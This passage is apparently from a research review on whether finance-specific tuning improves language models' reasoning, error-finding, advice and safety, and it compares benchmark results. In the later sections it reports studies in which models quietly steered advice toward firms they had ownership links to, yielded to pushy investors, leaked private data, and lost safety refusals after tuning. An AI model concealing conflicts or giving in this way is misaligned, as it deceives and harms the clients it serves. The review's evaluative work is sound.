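Qian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-o1*, tested whether training in general reasoning carries over to finance. They found that it does only partly, since models that did well on ordinary reasoning tests did worse on financial questions, especially those with long documents and several tables. They then trained their own Fin-o1 models on a collection of worked financial solutions they had made, and these models beat their base models. Of the three reinforcement learning methods they compared, only group relative policy optimization, which Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 also used, gave reliable gains. This is evidence that training in financial reasoning can work, at least for calculations from tables and reports like those in the training data.

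An outside test gave less favourable results for two of the three models. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) contains 290 question templates on 58 topics, from compound interest to risk management. A computer program fills in the numbers and works out every step, so no model can have memorised the answers. Ten versions of each template gave 2,900 questions. The steps make up 90% of the main score and the final answer 10%. A step counts only if its meaning resembles that of the correct step and its result is within 5% of the right number.

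That tolerance is too wide for some advice. Mr Chen's deposit would grow to about 554,359 yuan and his bond would return 560,000. A model that gave the bond's figure for the deposit would still be marked right, although the comparison between the deposit and the bond depends on that difference.

| Model | Extra training | Steps and answer | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none (base model of the next two) | 60.4 | 65.4% |
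| Fin-R1 | finance | 58.1 | 52.8% |
| DianJin-R1-7B | finance | 52.0 | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | mathematics | 55.4 | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 54.0 | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 43.3 | 32.3% |
| Fin-o1 8B | finance | 41.5 | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | none | 65.3 | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general reasoning | 51.2 | 29.0% |

Fin-R1's final-answer accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than its base model's, and DianJin-R1-7B's was 28 points lower. Across 2,900 questions, these gaps are too large to be due to chance. Fin-o1's developers have used both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B as base models. Fin-o1 beat each of them by about 20 points on final answers, but its steps matched the correct ones less well than theirs did.

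DeepSeek-R1's low score suggests that the test put some reasoning models at an unfair disadvantage. It is a strong reasoning model from the same family as DeepSeek-V3.1, yet it answered only 29% of the questions correctly. Xie and colleagues limited most replies to 4,096 tokens and used a program to pick out lines labelled "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. A model that reasons at length may run out of space or number its steps differently. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so they may have lost marks in the same way. This seems more likely than a real loss of arithmetic, because the larger DianJin-R1 improved at mathematics after tuning. The matched comparison therefore shows that these two models did worse under this prompt, but it is weak evidence that tuning damaged their reasoning.

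Xie and colleagues' results offer little support for their claim that training in finance or mathematics can substantially narrow the gap between small models and the leading ones. On average, the five finance-tuned models got 40% of final answers right, the four mathematics models 45% and the three small general-purpose models 43%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no extra training in either subject, was the best of these twelve small models on both measures.

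### Finding errors in financial documents

An adviser also has to notice errors in documents, such as a fund report that gives one growth rate in its text and another in its table. He, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* with FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese documents containing 4,123 errors. They had GPT-4o insert 15 common types of mistake, from impossible dates to contradictory clauses, and five experts checked the results. A model scores only if it finds the sentence containing the error and names the type of error.

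The score, called F1, combines precision (*P*), the share of reported errors that are real, with recall (*R*), the share of real errors that the model finds:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

GPT-4o found 79% of the general-knowledge errors, but only 39% of its error reports were correct, which gives an F1 of 52%.

| Model | Overall F1 |
|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (base model of Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1-7B) | 9.9% |
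| DianJin-R1-7B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning switched off | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned on this task | 53.9% |
| Human readers | 63.6% |

DianJin-R1-7B improved on its base model most where financial training should help. Its score roughly doubled on errors of financial knowledge (8.3% to 17.2%) and on errors that take financial reasoning to find (3.8% to 8.7%), but rose only from 14.7% to 18.7% on general errors. Fin-R1 did not find more than 4% of the errors in any category. The two developers started from the same model and trained it on financial reasoning with similar methods, but one raised the score and the other lowered it, so financial tuning does not consistently help or hurt on this task.

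Qwen3-8B, a newer general-purpose model of about the same size, scored far above both. He and colleagues explain that the base model's abilities largely determine how much financial tuning can improve it. Most of Qwen3-8B's lead came from reasoning, since its score fell to 17.4% with reasoning switched off. DianJin-R1-7B also reasons before it answers, so Qwen3's general training in reasoning helped much more here than DianJin-R1's financial training.

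A base model's score is not a strict ceiling on what tuning can achieve. When He and colleagues tuned Qwen3-14B on examples of this task, its score rose by nearly 11 points and passed GPT-4o's. Some of that gain may come from learning patterns in GPT-4o's errors, because GPT-4o had generated the training and test errors in the same way. Tuning on other financial tasks moved the score by six or seven points in either direction, while a newer base model raised it by 30.

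### Exam questions with facts removed

Clients sometimes leave out facts as well as misstate them. *RealFin* removes needed facts from exam questions. It also has a version in which "none of the above" is not the answer, and Dai and colleagues compared scores on that version with scores on the complete questions.

| Model (% correct) | English, complete | English, altered | Chinese, complete | Chinese, altered |
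|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-mini | 80.6 | 89.0 | 80.8 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 78.4 | 88.8 | 76.3 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.6 | 86.3 | 81.1 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4 | 89.1 | 10.5 | 84.6 |
| DianJin-R1-32B (finance-tuned) | 73.0 | 88.3 | 13.8 | 77.7 |
| XuanYuan3-70B (finance-tuned) | 58.5 | 84.7 | 11.2 | 69.1 |
| Fin-R1 (finance-tuned) | 54.1 | 83.7 | 7.6 | 73.1 |

In English, every model in the table did better after the researchers removed a fact from the questions. The scoring helps explain this, because they kept the answer from the complete question and a model earned the mark if it assumed the usual value of the missing fact. Some altered questions may also have become easier. One published example asks which extra fact is needed to calculate a consumption tax, which is a complete question in itself.

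The finance-tuned models scored much closer to the general-purpose ones on the altered questions, but this doesn't mean they coped better with missing facts. A model can get the mark by making a lucky assumption, which is risky for a client. For example, a model that assumed Mr Chen could leave his money alone for three years would get the mark, even though he might need it in eighteen months.

Fin-R1's score of 7.6% on complete Chinese questions is low enough to need checking. Dai and colleagues required every reply in JSON, a strict computer-readable format, and estimate that this lowered the finance-tuned models' scores by 3 to 4 points. They also did not use the format that Fin-R1's developers recommend, in which the model reasons between special markers before it answers, and nobody measured how that affected its score.

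Scores in the appendix also suggest that leaving out unreadable replies raises two models' results by only about three percentage points. DianJin-R1-32B gets 16.9% there, instead of 13.8% on the same questions. Both figures fit 42 correct answers, out of 249 and 304 questions respectively, so 55 replies were probably unreadable. GPT-OSS-20B's figures, 12.0% and 8.9%, fit 27 correct answers out of 225 and 304.

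Fin-R1's good results on the altered Chinese questions, with the same JSON prompt, are another reason to doubt that format alone is the explanation. The published examples of complete Chinese questions each require two or three letters as the answer. Choosing at random among all combinations of two or more letters would be right about 9% of the time, so the models run on the researchers' own machines did about as well as guessing. The cause is unclear, but it affected models both with and without financial tuning.

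The English scores on complete questions are more useful. DianJin-R1-32B came within a point of DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model about 20 times its size. Without a score for its base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, we can't tell how much tuning contributed to that result.

### Why a gain may not carry over to advice

Tuning makes a model more likely to give the answers in its training data, even when they don't fit the question. The FinGPT version tested in *RealFin* was trained mainly on examples of news sentiment. It answered 2% of the complete English exam questions correctly, and Dai and colleagues found that it often replied "positive" or "negative" instead of choosing an option. A model that does this would be useless to Mr Chen, even if it sorts headlines well.

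Milder tuning can largely preserve a model's other abilities without improving them. When He and colleagues tuned Qwen3-14B to find errors, it gained 11 points on that task, but its scores on five other financial tasks changed little. It gained about two points on classifying texts, lost two on identifying relations between companies and other entities, and lost less than one on multiple-choice questions. Giving advice is even less like finding errors than these tasks are, so a model would probably need training examples of conversations with clients to improve at it.

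Forgetting can cancel a gain even within finance. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary instruction tuning on financial examples reduced a model's financial ability. Two remedies limited the loss. One was self-distillation, in which a model learns from answers that it wrote itself, so training pulls it less far from its earlier behaviour. The other was to merge the tuned model with the original:

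*θ = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁*

where *θ₀* stands for the original weights, *θ₁* for the tuned ones and *λ* for the share taken from the tuned model. If tuning moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, merging with *λ* = 0.5 would set it at 0.25. The merged model keeps some of the new skill and recovers some of the old.

Tuning on non-financial material can also make a model forget. FinED-Bench included an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tuned on DeepSeek-R1's general reasoning. It scored 23%, against 40% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B, and He and colleagues suspect that the tuning damaged some of the model's original abilities.

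Even when tuning produces a lasting gain, a newer general-purpose model can soon surpass it, because the tuned model does not improve when its base model's maker releases a better one. Alibaba released Qwen3-8B in April 2025, the same month that Zhu and colleagues presented DianJin-R1. On FinED-Bench, Qwen3-8B led DianJin-R1-7B by four times as much as DianJin-R1-7B had gained from tuning. *ASDA* (2026), which proposes adapting models without changing their weights, calls the result of tuning "model-locked expertise", because a developer has to train again whenever the base model changes. At the prices in *FinLoRA*, retraining might cost very little, but the firm would also have to check that the new version had not lost anything its clients rely on, which is much harder for advice than for accounting tags.

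## Does it help to train a model on advice itself?

Most finance-tuned models learn from news, company filings and exam questions. A more direct approach is to train the model on sample advice, as developers did with InvestLM in 2023. Developers did the same in 2025 with a personal-finance model, using examples that account for the client's state of mind, and with Fin-Ally, a chatbot trained to be polite.

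The developers all report good results, but none had independent judges compare the tuned model's advice with its base model's. The clearest sign that training on advice can improve its substance comes from a 2026 model that advises businesses, not investors.

### InvestLM and its six experts

In *InvestLM*, Yang, Tang and Tam (2023) tuned LLaMA-65B, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 1,335 examples. They reasoned that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from its original training, so a few good examples would be enough to teach it how to answer investors. The largest groups were 329 analyst exam questions and 205 well-rated answers from an online forum on quantitative finance. Another 200 each came from journals, textbooks and text-analysis tasks, and 80 came from company filings. Only 119 examples, about 9%, were general questions about investing. ChatGPT and Claude 2 drafted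 answers to these, and the researchers checked and paraphrased the best ones.

The researchers wrote 30 new questions and collected one answer to each from InvestLM, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 in August 2023. Six financial experts, including hedge fund managers and analysts, compared InvestLM's answers with each of the other models' answers and said whether either was significantly better. They rated InvestLM as equal to or better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but mostly preferred Claude 2. The paper's summary that InvestLM was comparable to all three therefore overstates how well it did against Claude 2.

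The instructions told the experts that a better answer is "more accurate, concise and logical" and helps with investment decisions, but did not mention whether the answer suits a particular client. In one published example, the question was whether to buy, hold or sell railway shares after a company's disappointing results. InvestLM recommended holding. GPT-4 explained when each choice might make sense and said the decision depended on the investor's appetite for risk. A fund manager might well prefer the first answer, but the second is closer to what suitability rules require for someone like Mr Chen.

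Yang and colleagues did not have the experts compare InvestLM with its base model, LLaMA, because they thought this would be unfair when LLaMA had never had instruction tuning. They did compare the two on nine text-analysis tasks, and InvestLM did better on eight. The average relative gain was 28%, against 138% for a 7-billion-parameter version, which started from much lower scores. Tuning may therefore help a large model less. Adding 52,000 general-purpose examples to the small model's training data made it worse on every task. This suggests that the financial content mattered, although that many examples on any subject would swamp the original 1,335.

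*Multimodal Gen-AI for Fundamental Investment Research* (Li, Chang and Wang, 2024), a Stanford project, came closer to a matched comparison on advice. The researchers tuned GPT-3.5 on just over 30 questions and answers, mainly from portfolio managers and analysts. Eight finance professionals compared the tuned and untuned models' answers to seven questions, and found the tuned model's more relevant, logical and specific. Asked whether it was a good idea to bet on a fall in Tesla's share price, the untuned model declined to give specific advice, while the tuned one leaned towards yes. Training on so few examples can make a model more willing to take a position, but is unlikely to make it better at judging whether that position is right.

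InvestLM's parity with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is weak evidence of how it would compare with today's models, which score much higher on finance exams. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave older and newer models the same mock exams for financial analysts. On the second of three levels, GPT-3.5 scored at most 48%, GPT-4 70% and GPT-5 94%. On written answers at the third level, which covers building portfolios, GPT-4 scored 58% and Gemini 3.0 Pro 92%, as graded by another language model.

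InvestLM's advantage in giving advice, which exams don't measure, has probably shrunk too. The experts said the GPT models were often vague, but general-purpose models now readily give a percentage to hold in stocks, as all seven did in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues. General-purpose models also wrote the most personal replies in the simulation by Gong and colleagues.

### Advice written by language models

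Professionals' time is expensive, so some developers have language models write the sample advice, which is then called synthetic data. Theerthala (2025), in *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains*, took about 19,000 personal-finance questions from Reddit. Debt was the most common subject, and about one question in six concerned investing. Language models worked through each question in five steps:

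1. Identify the main problem, the people it affects and the important financial facts.
2. Retrieve passages from a collection on personal finance and another on the psychology of money, and summarise what is relevant.
3. Judge the person's emotions, how certain they sound and what they want from the reply, pointing to the words that show it.
4. Turn all this into instructions for the reply, including its tone.
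5. Write the reply.

At each step, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini ranked several versions and sent the best one to the next step. If Mr Chen had written that he was nervous about locking up his apartment money, the reply would probably have acknowledged his worry and discussed early withdrawal. No step was designed to ask him about his plans if he didn't mention the apartment.

Theerthala tuned Qwen3-8B on these examples and compared it with seven general-purpose models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The first test measured how closely each model's answers to 500 questions matched reference answers. The reference answers were produced by the same five steps as the training examples, which should have favoured the tuned model. It scored highest on a measure of fluency but sixth of eight on similarity of meaning.

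In the second test, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 ranked the eight models' replies to 504 newer questions. The tuned model came fourth for relevance and around the middle for accuracy. The paper says the tuned model beat every other model below 14 billion parameters, but in the detailed results Gemma 3 12B ranked above it for accuracy, plausibility and relevance.

The paper also emphasises cost. Answering the 504 questions cost $0.96 with the tuned model and $22.33 with QwQ-32B, the largest rival. But untuned Llama 3 8B cost $0.94, so the saving comes from the model's size, and a firm could get it without tuning. Neither test included the untuned Qwen3-8B, so we can't tell whether training on the 19,000 examples improved its advice.

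The tuned model's main weakness was that it invented facts, such as grants that did not exist, or gave out-of-date tax brackets. In one example, a person in their early fifties asked whether to convert a whole retirement account at once, which would push their income into a tax bracket of 32% to 35%. The tuned model recommended doing so and then described the conversion wrongly for the tax form. A 32-billion-parameter model explained that the conversion could be spread over time. A sympathetic tone would make the tuned model's answer more persuasive but no safer.

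The judges' preferences are open to question too. Another person had $25,000 they might need at any moment, and the tuned model suggested putting all of it in a savings account. This was suitable advice, but the judge preferred a longer reply that also covered bonds and fixed-term deposits.

### Fin-Ally and preference optimisation

Das, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-Ally*, built their training set by rewriting threads from financial forums as 1,417 short conversations. Three finance and economics students did most of the rewriting. Two financial professionals scored early samples, and a doctoral student in computer science reviewed the rest.

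Before Fin-Ally answers, a second model predicts what the user wants and adds the prediction to the prompt. When a user asked how stocks and bonds differ and which to consider first, the second model predicted that the user wanted to buy a bond, whereas a human adviser would have asked what the user wanted.

After instruction tuning on these conversations, Das and colleagues trained the model, Gemma 2 9B, with direct preference optimisation. This method uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, and a comparison with the model's earlier version discourages it from drifting too far. In the standard form, which Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory*, training minimises

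*L = −ln σ(β[ln(p⁺/p₀⁺) − ln(p⁻/p₀⁻)])*

Here *p⁺* and *p⁻* are the model's probabilities for the better and worse answers, *p₀⁺* and *p₀⁻* are the same probabilities before this stage of training, *β* is a scaling factor, and *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, *σ* is 0.5 and *L* is 0.69. If *β* is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, *σ* rises to 0.8 and *L* falls to 0.22.

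What the model learns depends on how the two answers in each pair differ. In Fin-Ally's pairs, the preferred answer was polite and relevant, and the rejected one was sarcastic, stereotyped or misleading. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers and two financial experts checked them. In many of these pairs, a model could learn to identify the preferred answer from its tone alone. A pair meant to teach suitability would have to contain two polite answers, one of which recommends risky shares for Mr Chen's apartment money.

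| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 23.8 | 33.2 |
| With guesses about the user | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| With preference optimisation | 34.9 | 42.1 |
| With both | 36.8 | 52.0 |

Preference optimisation clearly changed the replies, but neither score measures whether the advice was sound. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a reply shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Keep the money in a deposit because you need it in eighteen months." A reply that replaced "deposit" with "cryptocurrency" would still match 12 of the 13 words.

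The paper's error analysis shows the same problem. On a question about shares listed on two exchanges, a tuned version of Mistral 7B wrongly described the second exchange as a backup, while the matching version of Gemma gave a mostly correct answer. Yet across the whole test, the two versions scored less than one point apart on both word overlap and politeness. Human raters also scored 140 samples for fluency, adequacy, consistency, use of financial terms and readability, but only adequacy comes close to measuring whether the advice was good.

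In *AlignTune*, Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) rely on similar scores to claim that their model beat a leading one. They tuned Qwen3-4B on wealth-management conversations, which raised its score on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, from 0.03 to 0.27. GPT-5 scored 0.12. This is a matched comparison, but the reference answers came from the same dataset as the training examples, so the tuned model had been trained on similar wording. In a companion test on retail banking, GPT-5 scored about half as much as the untuned 4-billion-parameter model. Lyngkhoi and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5's chatty style, which is plausible. If so, the score depends too much on style to support their conclusion that small specialist models do better in wealth management.

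### Independent judges and unfamiliar questions

A convincing test would compare the tuned model with its base model on advice questions unlike the training examples, and the judges would have no stake in the result.

| Model | Test questions | Judges | Base model in the same test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvestLM | 30 questions written by its developers | Six financial experts, and GPT-4 | No |
| Theerthala's model | 504 newer questions from Reddit | DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 | No |
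| Fin-Ally | Conversations from its own dataset | Automatic scores and expert annotators | Not reported |

InvestLM's experts are the most credible judges, although its developers chose the questions and told the experts what to value. Theerthala excluded judges from any model family used to build the system, but took the questions from the same website as the training data. Fin-Ally's test was the least independent. Ross and Lo tested which facts about a client affected the advice of general-purpose models, but none of these three teams ran such a test.

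### Can a model outgrow its teacher?

A model trained on synthetic advice may also inherit the limits of the model that wrote it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident, well-organised style but were less accurate than ChatGPT, and human raters still liked them. This is a serious risk in financial advice, since few clients could spot a mistake about a tax form.

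Of the three models, InvestLM depends least on training data generated by another language model. Theerthala's sample replies came entirely from language models, and Fin-Ally's preference pairs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which failed all three exam levels in the tests by Patel and colleagues. Experts can remove bad answers, but unless they write better ones, the training data can't contain much information that the model generating it lacked.

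The content of the sample advice can also change more than the advice a model gives. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that training a Llama model on risky financial advice shifted a measure of self-interest by 41 percentage points, compared with training it on prudent advice. In a Qwen model, the shift was 6 points and may not be real. Training on prudent advice did not change the measure in either model.

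A model can outperform its teacher if its training adds information the teacher did not have. Cui and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter model write short-term outlooks from share-price charts, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the best ones. The small model then predicted the direction of prices about as well as its teacher (53% accuracy against 52%). They then had the small model write several outlooks for each chart, ranked them against the actual price movements, and used the rankings for preference optimisation. Its accuracy rose to 58%.

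The gain over the teacher was statistically significant, but the forecasts were still poor. Prices rose in 68% of the test cases, so always predicting a rise would have beaten every model in the study.

### Rewarding advice instead of copying it

Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, trained a model without sample answers. Their team at Intuit, a financial software company, had Qwen3.5-27B write 12 recommendations for each business, based on its accounts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored them on ten criteria, such as citing a figure from the accounts and naming the main risk, and any recommendation likely to cause serious harm scored zero. The team then trained Qwen on these scores using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method used for Fin-R1.

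A model trained this way may learn only to produce advice its judge prefers, so Ben Shoham and colleagues added a test that did not use the judge. A separate language model matched each recommendation to one of 60 standard business actions. The researchers then used past records to estimate how much gross profit grew at businesses that took the action, compared with similar businesses that took a different one.

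| Model | Judge's score (out of 10) | Estimated effect on yearly profit growth | Share of recommendations with a negative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, tuned | 9.51 | 0.023 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untuned | 8.46 | 0.017 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | 0.010 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | 0.008 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | 0.003 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.003 | 36% |

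Training raised the estimated effect by about a third, more than chance variation between runs could explain. But the untuned model was already ahead of every commercial model on this measure, and slightly more than half of the tuned model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 existed before training.

The judge had ranked the untuned model last. If its scores can differ so much from the estimated results in business advice, LLM judges' rankings of personal finance advice may also be unreliable.

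The estimates could be biased, because businesses that choose an action may differ from the others in ways the records don't show. A careful version of an action also gets the same score as a reckless one. The method suits a business better than a saver, because it assumes every client has the same goal, higher gross profit. One of the judge's criteria rewards advice the client can carry out without further analysis, so training on it would do little to encourage a model to ask Mr Chen when he needs his money.

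## Does financial tuning make advice safer or more compliant?

So far, there is more evidence that financial tuning weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests than that it improves the model's knowledge of what an adviser may not do. Developers train general-purpose models to refuse such requests, and further training on any subject, even regulations and compliance cases, may weaken that habit. One small finance-tuned model knew compliance rules about as well as GPT-5, but finance-tuned models were among the most likely to give in when a user pressed for a bad investment. In matched comparisons, small models refused slightly fewer harmful requests after financial tuning.

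### Knowing the rules and keeping to them

*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* presents CNFinBench, a benchmark with 29 tasks in three groups. The expertise tasks cover financial knowledge, calculations and reports, and the autonomy tasks cover planning and multi-step work with software. The integrity tasks cover compliance rules, fraud and users who want the model to do something improper. The researchers classed five of the 22 models they tested as finance-tuned, although the developers of one, TigerBot, describe it as a multilingual, multitask model.

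The table shows four of the tasks, each scored out of 100.

| Model | Compliance rules | Protecting data | Resisting a persistent investor | Checking an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 98.7 | 86.3 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.4 | 99.9 | 95.3 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.9 | 72.7 | 86.3 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.3 | 70.3 | 87.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 68.8 |
| TouchstoneGPT-7B (finance-tuned) | 54.4 | 83.5 | 61.3 | 47.5 |
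| Fin-R1 (finance-tuned) | 29.0 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 48.7 |
| TigerBot-70B (classed as finance-tuned) | 12.0 | 56.5 | 43.0 | 36.4 |
| ICE-INTERN-7B (finance-tuned) | 10.0 | 90.8 | 37.8 | 0.7 |
| FinGPT-MT (finance-tuned) | 6.2 | 64.9 | 31.5 | 0.0 |

TouchstoneGPT came fifth of the 22 models on compliance rules, which is impressive for a model with 7 billion parameters. It also beat GPT-5 on professional exam questions (57.9 to 50.5). But Fin-R1, another finance-tuned model of the same size, came fifteenth on compliance and scored 31.6 on the exams, so financial tuning doesn't reliably produce this knowledge. The published scores for basic financial knowledge can't be used to check this, because they are identical to the scores for reading reports for all 22 models, probably because one set was copied by mistake.

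The test with a persistent investor most closely resembles giving advice. In each of 50 conversations, a user spends four turns trying to get the model to endorse a poor investment decision. One user says that friends tripled their money in oil futures and asks whether the model would really pass up such a chance. The model starts with 100 points and loses some for each violation, and more for serious ones.

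The four lowest-scoring models of the 22 were all finance-tuned. TouchstoneGPT scored 34 points below GPT-5, although it did slightly better on the rules themselves. Small models may give in more easily regardless of their training, but Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model twice the size of TouchstoneGPT, scored 87. The researchers did not test the base models, so tuning may not be the cause of the low scores.

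Across all the models, the average number of violations in these conversations rose from 0.25 in the first turn to 0.51 in the fourth. A test with one question per client would therefore miss many of the violations. A test with cooperative clients would also miss many of them, as with ShiJianBench, where every adviser passed the compliance check.

A model can also score high on safety through incompetence, because it rarely leaks anything if it rarely produces a usable answer. ICE-INTERN protected data better than Claude Sonnet 4 did (90.8 to 82.7), but it scored zero on planning and database work.

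### Do the zeros reflect poor judgement?

In the "self-correction" task, a model judges whether a financial answer is right and corrects it if necessary. All five finance-tuned models scored below all 17 general-purpose ones. Fin-R1 scored 48.7, while DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 67.3. But Qwen2.5-72B, which is from the same family as Fin-R1's base model and has ten times as many parameters, scored only 53.0. Much of Fin-R1's deficit may therefore come from its base model.

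FinGPT-MT probably scored zero because its replies were unusable. The judges gave credit for the right verdict, a sound correction and following the instructions, so even a model that marked every answer correct should have earned some credit. FinGPT-MT also scored zero on eight other autonomy tasks. It was right on 7% of loan decisions with two possible outcomes, where guessing would be right about half the time. But it scored 60.5 for playing a financial role, so it could write acceptable text in some settings.

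The researchers limited replies to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some answers. GLM-4.5, a general-purpose model that did well on many other tasks, got only 2% of the same loan decisions right, so the problem was not confined to finance-tuned models. FinGPT's scores of zero are good evidence that this version would be hard to use as an adviser, but weak evidence about its judgement.

### Conflicts of interest and private information

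An adviser can know the rules and still favour an investment that benefits their firm. *FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this, using eight general-purpose models and three finance-tuned ones: Fin-R1, DianJin-R1-7B and XuanYuan-FinX1, a 70-billion-parameter model from the maker of XuanYuan3.

The researchers paired a company whose share price later rose with one whose price later fell. The model saw past prices and social media posts about both companies, along with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that gave it an ownership link to one of them. They then switched the link to the other company. The facts about the two investments stayed the same, so a model that put the client first would not have changed its choice.

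Most models shifted their advice towards whichever company they had an ownership link to, and they rarely mentioned the link. Telling them to be transparent made the bias worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the link as confidential, whereas an adviser would have a duty to disclose it.

Two finance-tuned models with the same base model had the highest and lowest disclosure rates. DianJin-R1 mentioned the link 14.1% of the time and Fin-R1 0.5%, while the general-purpose models ranged from 0.6% to 7.2%. DianJin-R1's higher rate may not mean better disclosure to clients, who might never see the long written reasoning where the researchers counted its mentions. For Fin-R1 and most of the others, they used a shorter explanation. Fin-R1 chose the rising company most often, but Hu and colleagues suspect that its training data overlapped with the test.

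The finance-tuned models did worst on privacy. Hu and colleagues gave each model invented personal details, such as bank account numbers, and asked questions it should not have answered. All three finance-tuned models almost never refused. The researchers blame fine-tuning, which is plausible, but they did not test the base models, which may have done just as badly.

On two other tests, the finance-tuned models did better. When the researchers removed the numbers needed to answer a question, these models invented an answer 25% to 31% of the time, within the general-purpose models' range of 18% to 39%. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 were among the best at predicting loan defaults without changing their answer when the applicant's age, gender or race changed. This result matters for lending, but it doesn't show that they would recommend suitable investments.

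### Refusals before and after tuning

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, provides the matched comparison that was missing for finance, although only for very small models. He tuned three of them on 15,000 examples of financial questions and news sentiment, and gave each model 200 harmful requests before and after tuning. He repeated the tuning three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

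| Model | Harmful requests not refused, before | After financial tuning | Truthfulness score, before | After financial tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5% | 4.3% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 11.2% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 99.8% | 0.37 | 0.35 |

For Gemma and Llama, the increase is about five or six requests out of 200. TinyLlama refused none of the requests even before tuning. The truthfulness score, which matters more to an ordinary saver, measures whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. It fell for Gemma and rose slightly for Llama, so the same financial examples can make one model less accurate and another more accurate.

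This study also shows how easily a test can exaggerate the harm. Paramkusham first counted refusals with a program that looked for phrases such as "I can't", typed with a straight apostrophe. Llama often used a curly apostrophe, so the program missed many refusals. After tuning on legal text, the model appeared to accept 70% of harmful requests, but the corrected figure was 10%.

Other studies also find that training on harmless data can weaken refusals. Fraser and colleagues repeated their tuning runs, and compliance with harmful requests rose every time. Results also varied more across repeated tests of one tuned model than across repeated tests of its base model. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports similar safety losses after tuning on mathematics, code and sentiment labels. Sentiment labels are common in financial tuning.

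Medical studies have compared larger models with their specialist-tuned versions. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and a version tuned on medical material scored 4.50. The drop was larger for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one medically tuned model was consistently safer than its base model, while several others were less safe. Specialist tuning therefore doesn't always reduce safety, but developers can't assume that a tuned model will be as safe as its base model.

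Refusal tests have limited relevance to most clients. Mr Chen isn't asking for help with money laundering, and a model could refuse every criminal request and still recommend risky shares for his apartment money. If training makes a model refuse fewer of those requests, that matters more to the firm that runs it. It would matter to Mr Chen mainly if the same training also made the model less willing to warn him or disagree with him, which these studies did not measure.

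### Restoring refusals without retraining

The effect of adding safety examples to the training data depends partly on which examples are used. When Paramkusham mixed such examples into Gemma's financial training, the model accepted 2%, 15% or 70% of harmful requests, depending on the random seed. Most of the examples showed helpful answers rather than refusals, which probably taught the model to comply.

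Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, instead change the tuned model's weights directly. They compare the base model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity that makes refusal more likely. They then strengthen this pattern in the tuned model:

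*W′ = W + αrrᵀW̃*

Here *W* is one of the tuned model's weight matrices, *r* is the refusal direction from the base model, *W̃* is the part of *W* that is most active on harmful requests, and *α* sets the strength of the change. Because the change works through *W̃*, it should strongly affect how the model responds to harmful requests but have little effect on how it answers a question about savings.

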